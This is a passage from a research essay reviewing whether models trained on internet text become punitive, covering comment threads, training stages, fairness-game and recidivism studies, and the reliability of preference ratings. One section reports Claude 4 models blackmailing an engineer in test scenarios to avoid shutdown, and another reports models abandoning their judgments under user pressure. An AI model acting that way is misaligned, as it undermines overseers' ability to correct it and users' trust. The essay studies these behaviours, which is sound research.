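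The harshest material comes from a crime forum in a regional Australian city. Milton and Petray (2020), in *The Two Subalterns*, analysed 1,200 comments from seven discussion threads posted in late 2017. Some people proposed prison or boot camps for young offenders. Others wanted to shoot offenders, drown them at sea or feed them to animals. Members directed much of their anger at courts and politicians, whom they accused of pampering offenders and ignoring law-abiding citizens. The researchers chose threads relevant to punitiveness, so the study can't show how common such comments are. They warn that the results can't be generalised to the wider community, or even to all the forum's members.

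Other researchers have been less careful about inferring public opinion from posts. *Public discourse towards volunteering in prisons* examined 101,349 English-language tweets, found that anger was the most common emotion, and concluded that the public views volunteering in prisons negatively. The topic with the most tweets was volunteering as an alternative to jail or a way to shorten a sentence. Someone who tweeted angrily about that might think an offender got off lightly, or object to the prison system, without having anything against volunteers.

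The idea that posted opinion is more punitive than poll answers is plausible, but no study appears to have tested it by comparing punitive posts with a survey of the same population. A good study would give a random sample the details of a real case, ask each person what sentence they would give, and then record who posted about the case and what they wrote. *Gender and Violence in Online Media & Comments*, a thesis, makes a partial comparison. It coded 371 Facebook comments on news about violence, then ran an experiment in which 537 survey respondents commented on news reports. Asking people to comment reduces the problem that only a vocal few choose to write. But the thesis measured the themes and civility of the comments, so it can't establish whether the Facebook commenters wanted more punishment than the respondents did.

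### More than comment threads

The web also includes court judgments and criminology, and some forums encourage people to consider opposing views. On Reddit's Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Toxicity was very low throughout the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, with or without reminders to be civil.

Some people on Twitter did weigh the evidence after Hernandez's conviction. Several pointed to the missing murder weapon and the lack of witnesses and motive, and one compared the case with O. J. Simpson's. Social media can also carry the views of people newspapers and universities have tended to ignore, including prison abolitionists, although Ravid and Dror doubt that it gives minorities a fair hearing.

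The balance also depends on whether we count writers or words. A 10,000-word judgment contains about as much text as 400 tweets of 140 characters, so a few judges can outweigh a large crowd when text is weighted by length. This is how text is weighted in pretraining unless developers adjust the mixture.

More text from courts would not necessarily make the collection milder. A judge can write 10,000 words to justify a life sentence, and philosophers have written whole books defending retribution. Published judgments also don't represent sentencing as a whole, because courts rarely publish detailed reasons for a routine fine.

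## Do models trained on internet text become punitive?

Even if opinion about crime is harsher online than elsewhere, a model that learns from it won't necessarily be harsh. After pretraining, it can imitate both an angry commenter and an appeal judge without siding with either.

When a prompt leaves open who is writing, the model's answer depends on which writers usually follow such a prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of the people who answer "Are the courts too soft?" online are angry commenters and 40 percent are lawyers. If 90 percent of the commenters and 20 percent of the lawyers say yes, the answer from a model that has learned these proportions will be yes 62 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). If post-training cuts the commenters' weight to 10 percent, the figure falls to 27 percent, although the model can still imitate a commenter as well as before.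 Real models don't keep a list of speakers with percentages, but post-training could change the opinions they express in roughly this way without erasing what they learned from the web.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Pretraining alone can give a model a noticeable slant. In 2021 researchers asked an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had had very little post-training, to summarise laws, speeches and works of philosophy from several countries. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summaries often drifted towards American values. One summary presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and another turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, into a case for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations documents stayed closer to the originals.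 Although each source text had clear values, the model moved towards what was common in its training data, which was more than 93 percent English. The paper gives examples but does not measure how often the drift happens, and the model no longer exists.

Post-training can change a model's stated opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four small pretrained models from the Llama and Qwen families on example answers. They questioned the models repeatedly during training on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early. For one Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. The example answers in that case came from people's conversations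 with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. When trained on a different set of examples, the same model hardly became more neutral and instead gave more answers in favour of immigration. Two developers could therefore start from the same web text and end up with models that express different opinions.

The next stage of training, which uses people's choices between pairs of answers, changed the models' opinions much less. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so the models could learn little about values from them. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the paired answers expressed conflicting values, this stage changed the models' opinions too.

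Post-training can also exaggerate the majority view in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They trained pretrained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying each group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 points. When the models had to answer immediately, they sided with the larger group more often than its share of the examples. When they reasoned first, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. If punishment works the same way, a model trained on examples in which 70 percent of the answers are harsh could give harsh answers more than 70 percent of the time.

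Such a slant can be hard to undo. A second round of training on balanced example answers removed it, but training on balanced comparisons between answers left most of it in place. New models trained on a slanted model's answers also picked up the slant, even when the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. This matters because developers often use one model to write training examples for another.

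Both studies tested small models' responses on public issues. A model could learn to stay neutral on whether courts are too lenient and still recommend a long sentence when a user describes a burglar.

### When post-training leaves a gap

Anthropic thinks pretraining helps explain why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May, considers three explanations: post-training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour spread from training on unrelated tasks, or safety training had a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers now mostly favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with software tools.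 They think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI often go.

Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had mainly shaped how the model plays the character called Claude. When the researchers trained a pretrained model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent of trials, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through post-training.

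This is good evidence that documents and stories can change how a model acts, but weaker evidence that hostile AIs in science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues call fiction only the "most likely" source of the model's expectations. They added stories about good AIs but did not test removing stories about hostile ones, and good examples might reduce blackmail even if something other than fiction caused it.

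If this is right, punitive web text may influence a model most in settings that its developers didn't anticipate. A company might carefully train its chatbot to discuss crime with users, but never train it to sort parole files or draft sentencing reports on its own.

### Delphi and the trouble with quick verdicts

Delphi, an older system, learned directly from people's quick moral judgments. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021. Users typed in an action and Delphi replied with a short verdict, such as "It's wrong". Its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit, but the judgments came mostly from crowd workers, who saw a brief description and couldn't ask about the circumstances.

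Users soon found that they could reverse Delphi's verdicts by rewording a statement. Delphi approved of genocide if it made everybody happy, and rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. The researchers added warnings to the site and retrained the system to handle statements about race and gender better. These failures suggest that a model trained on first reactions may be more prone to erratic judgments than to harsh ones. They had little to do with excessive punitiveness, and approving of genocide is closer to excessive leniency.

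Researchers now use the Norm Bank to test other models, some of which are also easily swayed. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether each of 500 actions from it was wrong. Before each question they inserted an irrelevant passage, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones raised the probability that Qwen3-4B, a small model, would answer "It's wrong" by more than 15 percentage points. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, showed no significant change. Tests of how punitive a small model is should therefore vary the surrounding text.

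### A game in which models punished more than people

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults in a game about fairness and found that the models were far more willing to punish. In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with a partner, either equally or keeping up to 20. An observer, who had 10 points and was unaffected by the split, could do nothing or reduce the first player's earnings to zero, which required giving up 0 to 9 points. The partner gained nothing from the punishment.

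The main study had 1,017 human observers. The researchers also created 1,017 agents with each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each agent received a profile of one participant, with their age, gender and scores on psychological tests, including a test of sensitivity to injustice. The versions tested date from January 2024 to May 2025, so all four models are now old.

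All the models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished in half of all rounds, a model with 12 times the odds would punish in 92 percent of them.

People punished more as the split became less fair, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models responded less to the degree of unfairness. They rarely punished an equal split, almost always punished a 16 to 14 split, and punished about as often when the split was more unequal. The price generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. Punishment always took all of the person's points, so a model that punished a 16 to 14 split took 16 points from someone who had kept one more than a fair share.

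Liu, Dai and colleagues found that the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering, were closer to people overall. On a measure of how differently emotion and cost influenced decisions, o3-mini was 4.7 units from people and DeepSeek-R1 was 5.9, compared with 8.9 for DeepSeek-V3 and 19.0 for GPT-3.5. But models closer to people on this measure did not always punish less, as DeepSeek-R1 punished more often than GPT-3.5.

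Before deciding, observers rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. A second study, with 142 people and another set of agents, tested whether the rating itself made a difference. Rating increased punishment among both people and models, and every model except o3-mini showed a larger increase than people did. The models could still have merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, although the researchers argue that the result rules this out. Novels and comment threads are full of people who say they are furious and then retaliate, so a model that only imitated them would also punish more after reporting a strong negative feeling.

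The high rates of punishment have other possible explanations. Points are worth nothing to a model, which may be why the number of points it had to give up to punish had so little influence. The models may also have learned from the many economics papers about this game that observers are expected to punish unfairness. All four models had been post-trained, so the results can't show whether the severity came from web text or from later training. Taking points from a stranger in a game is also very different from choosing a prison sentence.

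### Models that excuse and models that oppose execution

Models look much milder when they judge personal conflicts. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a dispute and ask readers whether they were at fault. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) gave four models 11,270 of these posts, each with at least 70 percent agreement among readers. They rewrote each post in four versions, varying the genders of the narrator and the other person.

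| Model | Share of verdicts blaming the narrator | Increase in the odds of blame when the other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4% | 3.5 times |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8% | 8.1 times |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 9.2 times |
| Qwen-32B | 25% | 2.7 times |

A low rate of blame doesn't by itself show that models are lenient, because many narrators may have done nothing wrong. But Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on the same forum that found models more lenient than its human judges. If models simply adopted the attitudes of the people who write on Reddit, they should blame narrators about as often as those people do.

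The gap between the first and last rows also suggests that later training matters. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model further trained on the output of a reasoning model, yet it blamed the narrator far less often than Qwen-32B did. The two may differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

The models assigned much more blame for the same conduct when the person who might have been wronged was a woman, while making the narrator a woman reduced the odds of blame by 9 to 52 percent. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that five models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of ChatGPT 5, had a stronger tendency than people to regard victims as more moral. A model that usually excuses the person it is judging could therefore become harsh when a prompt describes a sympathetic victim, as people can.

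Two older chat models gave mild answers to general questions about punishment. Hirose and Uchida (2025), in *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models*, put 436 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, ten times each in English, Japanese, Spanish and French. Asked whether it is better to have the death penalty, Gemini always said no. GPT-4o mini always said no in English and Spanish, nearly always in French, and eight times out of ten in Japanese. When the researchers asked again and added that their own opinion was yes, both models said no every time in all four languages, although GPT-4o mini often gave in to the user on other subjects.

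Both models also rejected revenge and corporal punishment in schools every time, and always agreed that people who had served sentences for serious crimes should be allowed to vote. GPT-4o mini consistently preferred letting judges adapt sentences to the case over applying the law rigidly. Gemini's rejections are less informative because it answered no to a wide range of questions, but that tendency can't explain its support for voting rights.

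Raw opinion tends to be harshest on general questions like these, so the mild answers are evidence that the finished models did not simply repeat it. However, both models date from 2024 and had to answer in a single word. Their developers may also have trained them to avoid endorsing violence, which would not necessarily affect how long a sentence they would choose for a burglar.

### Decisions about particular defendants

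Some models have been harsher when assessing particular people. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo short descriptions of 1,000 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. According to arrest records, 47.6 percent had done so. All three models predicted reoffending more often than that, while ordinary people and COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program used in American courts, came close to the true rate. The models were no more accurate than the people.

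Although different from a wish to punish, a pessimistic prediction can have the same effect when a court or parole board relies on it to decide whom to release. The predictions also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers told the models to ignore characteristics such as race and warned them that discrimination was illegal, the models in some cases predicted far less reoffending. If one added instruction can change a model's apparent severity this much, the model may not have a stable attitude to punishment.

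Many of the Tasmanian jurors called sentences too lenient in general but accepted the one in their own case. These results are roughly the reverse, since GPT-4o mini opposed harsh punishment in general, while the larger GPT-4o was too pessimistic about particular defendants. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that developers can't rely on a model's answers to poll questions to predict how it will treat an individual.

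More information about a defendant can also make models harsher. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models act as jurors and decide cases before and after reading a statement from the defendant. The models' decisions tended to become more severe after the statement, as did those of 12 people asked about 25 of the cases. The human sample is tiny, and the researchers used it only to check whether the models resemble people, but the result fits the evidence from juries and the Irish television audience, where further details did not reliably lead to mercy.

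### How to tell whether severity comes from the web

A punitive answer from a finished model could come from web text, from the examples used in post-training, or from the prompt. A mild answer is just as hard to interpret, because post-training may have hidden a harsher tendency that would return in an unfamiliar setting. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to test the same model before and after post-training. Bhatia and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but with general questions on subjects such as immigration.

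The test for punishment should include both kinds of question the Tasmanian jurors answered. Researchers could ask each version of the model whether sentences for burglary are usually too lenient, then give it the full details of a real burglary and ask what sentence it would give. The cases should be more recent than the training text, so that the model can't recall what the judge decided.

A pretrained model continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions, so researchers need to choose the text around a question carefully. If they place it in a comment thread, they will probably get a commenter's answer, and if they place it in a court judgment, they will get something closer to a judge's. They could use both settings to see how widely the model's answers vary, and several neutral ones to see which way it leans when nothing indicates who is writing.

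If web text makes models punitive, the pretrained version should lean towards severity in the neutral settings, and the finished version should still do so to some extent. If only the finished version is harsh, post-training is the more likely cause. Post-training could also make a model milder on the general question without shortening the sentences it recommends. Developers would then have changed how the model talks about punishment but not how much punishment it recommends.

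Finding that a pretrained model is harsh wouldn't show which part of the web made it so. To test whether comment threads are responsible, researchers would need to pretrain small models that differ only in their share of comment-thread text, and check whether those trained on more of it recommend longer prison sentences. Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the mixture of opinions in a similar way, but in post-training.

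## What do quick preference ratings record?

Developers also shape a model through preference ratings, so its severity may depend partly on how raters choose between two answers. Researchers have recently timed raters, tracked what they read, asked them the same question twice and secretly switched their choices. Very little of this work concerns crime, but it gives a good sense of how much thought raters put into a rating and how much the result depends on how they were asked.

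### What the rater sees

In *Command A* (2025), a technical report, the AI company Cohere describes a fairly thorough version of the usual choice between two answers, which it used to compare its model with competitors. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, could tick common faults, and then compared the two on a five-point scale, from one being "much better", through a tie, to the other being "much better". He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, point out that popular datasets often keep only the winner, which makes neutral or mixed judgments hard to record.

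de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters read before choosing. They took 1,000 items from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used public collection of preference ratings, blurred the text, and had 300 people uncover it with the mouse as they read. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words, which would take about a minute and a half at an ordinary reading speed. Raters often skipped the later parts of answers. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38 percent of trials, but to the prompt in only 26 percent. Skipping can be sensible when one answer is plainly worse, though a rater who stops halfway through a discussion of sentencing may miss the argument for the other side.

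Some choices take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), ranking two long answers to deliberately difficult questions took 419 seconds on average. Outsiders don't know how long the raters behind the leading models take.

Suppose a user asks how long a 19-year-old burglar should spend in prison. Unless the user includes a case file, the rater knows almost nothing about the burglar or the victim and has nobody to ask. The rating is then close to a first reaction, however long the rater spends on it.

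### From choices to scores

A reward model turns these choices into scores, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

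The right-hand side is the logistic function. When the scores are equal, d is 0 and the chance is 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

During training, each rating adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the chance that the reward model gave to the answer the rater actually chose. A confident wrong prediction therefore costs much more than a hesitant one. If a share p of raters choose A, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted chance equals p. Solving the formula for d then gives the lead that fits the ratings best:

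d = ln(p / (1 − p))

The Tasmanian jurors' answers about violent crime show what this can do. After reading the judge's remarks, 66 percent of them still said that sentences for violence were too lenient in general, but only 35 percent wanted a harsher sentence in the case they had heard. If raters split in the same proportions between a harsher and a milder answer, the harsher answer's lead would be:

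- for the general question, ln(0.66 / 0.34) ≈ +0.66
- for the particular case, ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ −0.62

Depending on the question, training would push the model towards severity or away from it. This is only an illustration, since the jurors were not rating model answers. Also, the 65 percent who didn't want a harsher sentence include both people who were content with the judge's sentence and people who wanted a milder one.

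A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it could in principle learn both results, but only if it were trained on ratings of both kinds of question. If nearly all its ratings about crime came from short, general prompts, it would have to extrapolate to predict how raters would respond to a detailed case, and it might well favor severity there too.

Many developers also keep only the majority's choice, which makes a 66 percent majority look the same as a unanimous one. The share p then becomes 1, which no finite lead can fit exactly, so the lead keeps growing until something else in the training stops it. Similarly, a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will pick the harsher one every time, whether its lead is 0.66 or 6.6.

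### Ratings without an opinion behind them

The formula works on any set of choices, including those of people who have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave answers that looked random when they were asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no view on the subject but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

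Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the ratings used to train models include many non-attitudes. They place ratings on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A non-attitude contains no information about the rater's values. A *constructed preference* contains a little, because the rater put it together on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings, and fits the rater's other views. Some ratings also come from faults in the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the instructions.

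PRISM is a public dataset in which people from around the world talked with 21 language models and scored the answers on a 100-point slider. Researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in which the same person had scored both. In 20 percent of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

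In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the exchanges were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as faults in the task, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts exclude the consistent ratings, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. Non-attitudes were typical of trivial exchanges like the greeting, where few people have any reason to hold a view. Exchanges about values mostly produced constructed preferences. One person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Constructed preferences are probably the bigger concern for questions about punishment too.

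PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) therefore treats these answers as "top of mind" preferences. Writing freely lets people explain themselves, but doesn't make them think for longer.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a second test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Some requests meant the same thing in different words. For these, 71 percent of paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

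When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's view of whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. The less consistent half of the raters had scored requests about 13 points lower on average, which made the group more permissive. Calling a request harmful is different from wanting to punish someone, but this result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that careless ratings always lean towards severity.

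The verdicts that remain after filtering aren't necessarily better. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which might explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. A consistent rater can also be badly informed. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Developers would also struggle to screen out inconsistent raters in advance, since demographic traits, political views and psychological measures did little to predict who was inconsistent.

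### Raters who don't notice a switched answer

In a 2005 experiment, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. The participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps, and many gave confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people rating AI answers. Each of 50 participants judged 20 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw their chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked why they had chosen it. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

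Participants noticed 9 percent of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's name, the "morning star", comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This doesn't mean that 91 percent of ratings are meaningless. Nobody switches the answers in ordinary training, so the data contain the rater's original choice. A participant may have had a good reason for the choice and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts it applied to, since the page no longer showed them side by side. A switch also counted as noticed only if the participant said so outright in the explanation. By a looser standard, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the switches.

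The experiment is better evidence about explanations. People can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made, and in Wu's data these reasons were no shorter than genuine ones and took about as long to write. Asking raters to explain themselves afterwards may therefore not separate thoughtful ratings from careless ones.

Models may not be more reliable judges than people. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers and then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 percent of trials. But when Wu said that the other answer was much better and asked the models to reconsider, the median model backed down 91 percent of the time.

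### Changing the question, or asking again later

"Which is better?" can mean several things. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with a simple driving game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. The vehicle may earn more points in one clip but make better decisions in another, so a rater could reasonably prefer either.

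The researchers wanted raters to judge the way their training algorithm assumed. They tried showing raters the relevant totals, training them in one way of judging, and changing only the question. Each approach had a significant effect in at least one setting, although changing the question worked less consistently than the others. The game's scoring rules stayed the same throughout, so the changes affected how people expressed a preference.

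Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that ratings are more like survey answers than direct observations of what people want. They also cite experiments in which people changed their judgments when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. A person rating two answers about burglary might ask which is fairer to the burglar, which is more useful to the user, or which opinion an AI ought to express, but the rating records only which answer they chose.

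Some choices also change when people face the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent, not far above chance, where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a very small sample, but developers who record only the winner can't tell the "much better" choices from the "slightly better" ones.

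Moral choices may be somewhat more stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as how long they had waited, how many children depended on them, and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session contained 60 choices, and six choices came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average. They changed it more often when the choice was hard. About two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, so ordinary raters may be less steady than the people who stayed.

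Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Models trained on the least stable participants' choices made more mistakes in predicting those choices.

Someone who first favoured the patient with no criminal record and later changed their answer may have decided on reflection that past crimes shouldn't affect medical care, or may just have been tired. We would want a model to learn from the first kind of change, but the two look the same in a list of choices. Keswani and colleagues therefore ask whether an AI should follow the earlier answer or the later one, and don't think that either is always right.

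### What a choice between two answers can't express

Even a careful rater with settled views can't express all of them by choosing between pairs. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) attributes this to people's concern for how a whole set of decisions turns out. For example, they may want equal treatment, or want harm not to fall mainly on one group.

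Sentencing raises many such concerns. Someone who believes that two burglars with similar records deserve similar sentences may have no fixed opinion on whether one of them should get six months or twelve, because the answer depends on what the other gets. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons within single cases can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, however many comparisons people make. A model could therefore learn to recommend sentences that raters approve one at a time but would find unfair if they saw them together.

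A rater may also be torn. Flanigan and Si give the example of choosing whether a runaway trolley should spare a person's mother or a thousand strangers. Someone with strong reasons on both sides may have no considered answer but must still pick an option when the choice is forced. The Bradley–Terry formula treats that pick as a noisy comparison of two scores. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Most of the examples involve simple decision rules, but Flanigan and Si argue that the same limits apply wherever developers use pairwise comparisons, including with language models.

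People also take shortcuts that standard models misrepresent. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how some people choosing between kidney patients cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the features in each patient's favour and chose the patient with more. A model that gives each extra dependent the same weight may predict many of these choices correctly but be wrong about people's reasons, so it could fail on an unusual case.

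Some evidence is more favourable to quick ratings. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used an automated tool to measure the tone of answers in nearly 8,000 PRISM conversations. Careful reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictors of a high score. This counts against the idea that raters reward the outbursts that do well on social media. But tone is separate from what an answer recommends, and a nuanced answer can still recommend a harsh punishment, such as ten years in prison.

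The same data gave conflicting results on rudeness. Answers that the tool rated as more toxic received lower scores on average. In conversations on controversial subjects, however, they were more likely to be a participant's top choice once the researchers accounted for other traits. Kyrychenko and colleagues think that reducing scores to a single winner may lose important details. On controversial subjects, a developer who trains on winners could reward toxic answers that training on scores would discourage.

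### Descriptive labels as a second route to harshness

Severity can also enter training data through labels that don't record preferences. A *descriptive label* records whether a rater thinks something has a factual feature, such as an aggressive appearance in a dog. A *normative label* records whether the rater thinks it breaks a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in an apartment building. If the rule bans exactly that feature, the two labels should match.

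Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people's descriptions of items implied rule violations more often than direct judgments did. The researchers made up four rules, each banning three features, and collected 2,000 images or short texts for each rule. Twenty people labelled each item descriptively, ticking which of the three features were present without knowing the rule, and any tick counted as a violation. Another 20 labelled it normatively, reading the rule and deciding whether the item broke it. The table gives the average increase, from normative to descriptive labelling, in the share of people whose answers implied a violation.

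| What people judged | Increase with descriptive labels |
|---|---|
| Clothing, under an office or school dress code | Less than 8 percentage points |
| Comments, under an online forum's policy | Less than 8 percentage points |
| Meals, under a school food policy | 15 to 20 percentage points |
| Dogs, under an apartment building's pet code | 15 to 20 percentage points |

People reported 11 of the 12 features more often when labelling descriptively, so the gap doesn't come only from how the researchers combined the features. Combining them can magnify errors, though. If each of three features had a 10 percent chance of a mistaken tick, independently of the others, 27 percent of items with none of these features would get at least one tick.

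Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. Telling the descriptive raters what setting the items were for, such as an office or school, didn't remove it. Asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it made no significant difference, and asking about the features before the verdict didn't either.

The researchers suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Wrongly finding that someone's skirt broke the dress code could harm the wearer, while wrongly calling the skirt short is a small mistake. In *Study*, an MIT news article about the research, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that "normative decisions are more lenient" in general, although the team didn't test why. Lovegrove similarly suspects that people show more humanity when they feel their answer about an offender matters.

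Models trained on the two kinds of label differed in the same way. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set and tested them against normative labels for new items. For all four rules, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more likely to predict a violation where the normative labels showed none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from randomly corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data.

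Zewe's article suggests that the same effect could lead to higher bail or longer sentences if courts used such models to predict reoffending. That goes well beyond the experiment, which involved dress codes and dogs. A program that predicts reoffending may also learn from arrest records instead of raters' descriptions, and those records have different faults. All the raters came from one online platform, and none had discussed the items or heard from anyone affected, so even the normative raters' milder labels were not informed judgments.

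Later work has mostly tested finished language models. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models asked whether someone had broken a rule considered its purpose as well as its wording, much as people do. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), however, found models more punitive than people about breaches of social norms, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models punished more than people did in the fairness game. The models in the 2026 study were also too ready to expect bystanders to step in. In most of the situations it covered, people usually do nothing. None of these studies varied the kind of label used in training, so they can't show whether descriptive labels contributed to the harshness.

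The question matters for newer reward models that score answers against a checklist. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a checklist with features such as whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user. Its model learns each feature's weight from people's overall choices, so those choices can correct for a feature that the checklist records too often. A checklist with fixed weights lacks this correction and could repeat the mistake of treating a list of features as an overall judgment.

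### Does the noise average out?

Developers can reply that ratings are reliable in large numbers, even if individual ones are not. This is largely true of random error. Suppose 66 percent of raters prefer the harsher answer, but each rater has a 20 percent chance of clicking the wrong one. The recorded share will be about 60 percent (0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2), and the harsher answer's lead, measured in log-odds, will fall from 0.66 to 0.39. It will still be ahead, as it would with any random error rate below 50 percent. More ratings won't restore the original lead, but they will make it clearer which answer most raters prefer.

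Wu tested this by training two small reward models on the Helpful and Harmless data after randomly reversing some of the choices. With 10 percent reversed, the smaller model's accuracy in picking the preferred answer fell by less than one percentage point. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive to the reversals, halving when about 16 percent of choices were reversed for one model and 33 percent for the other. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss this change.

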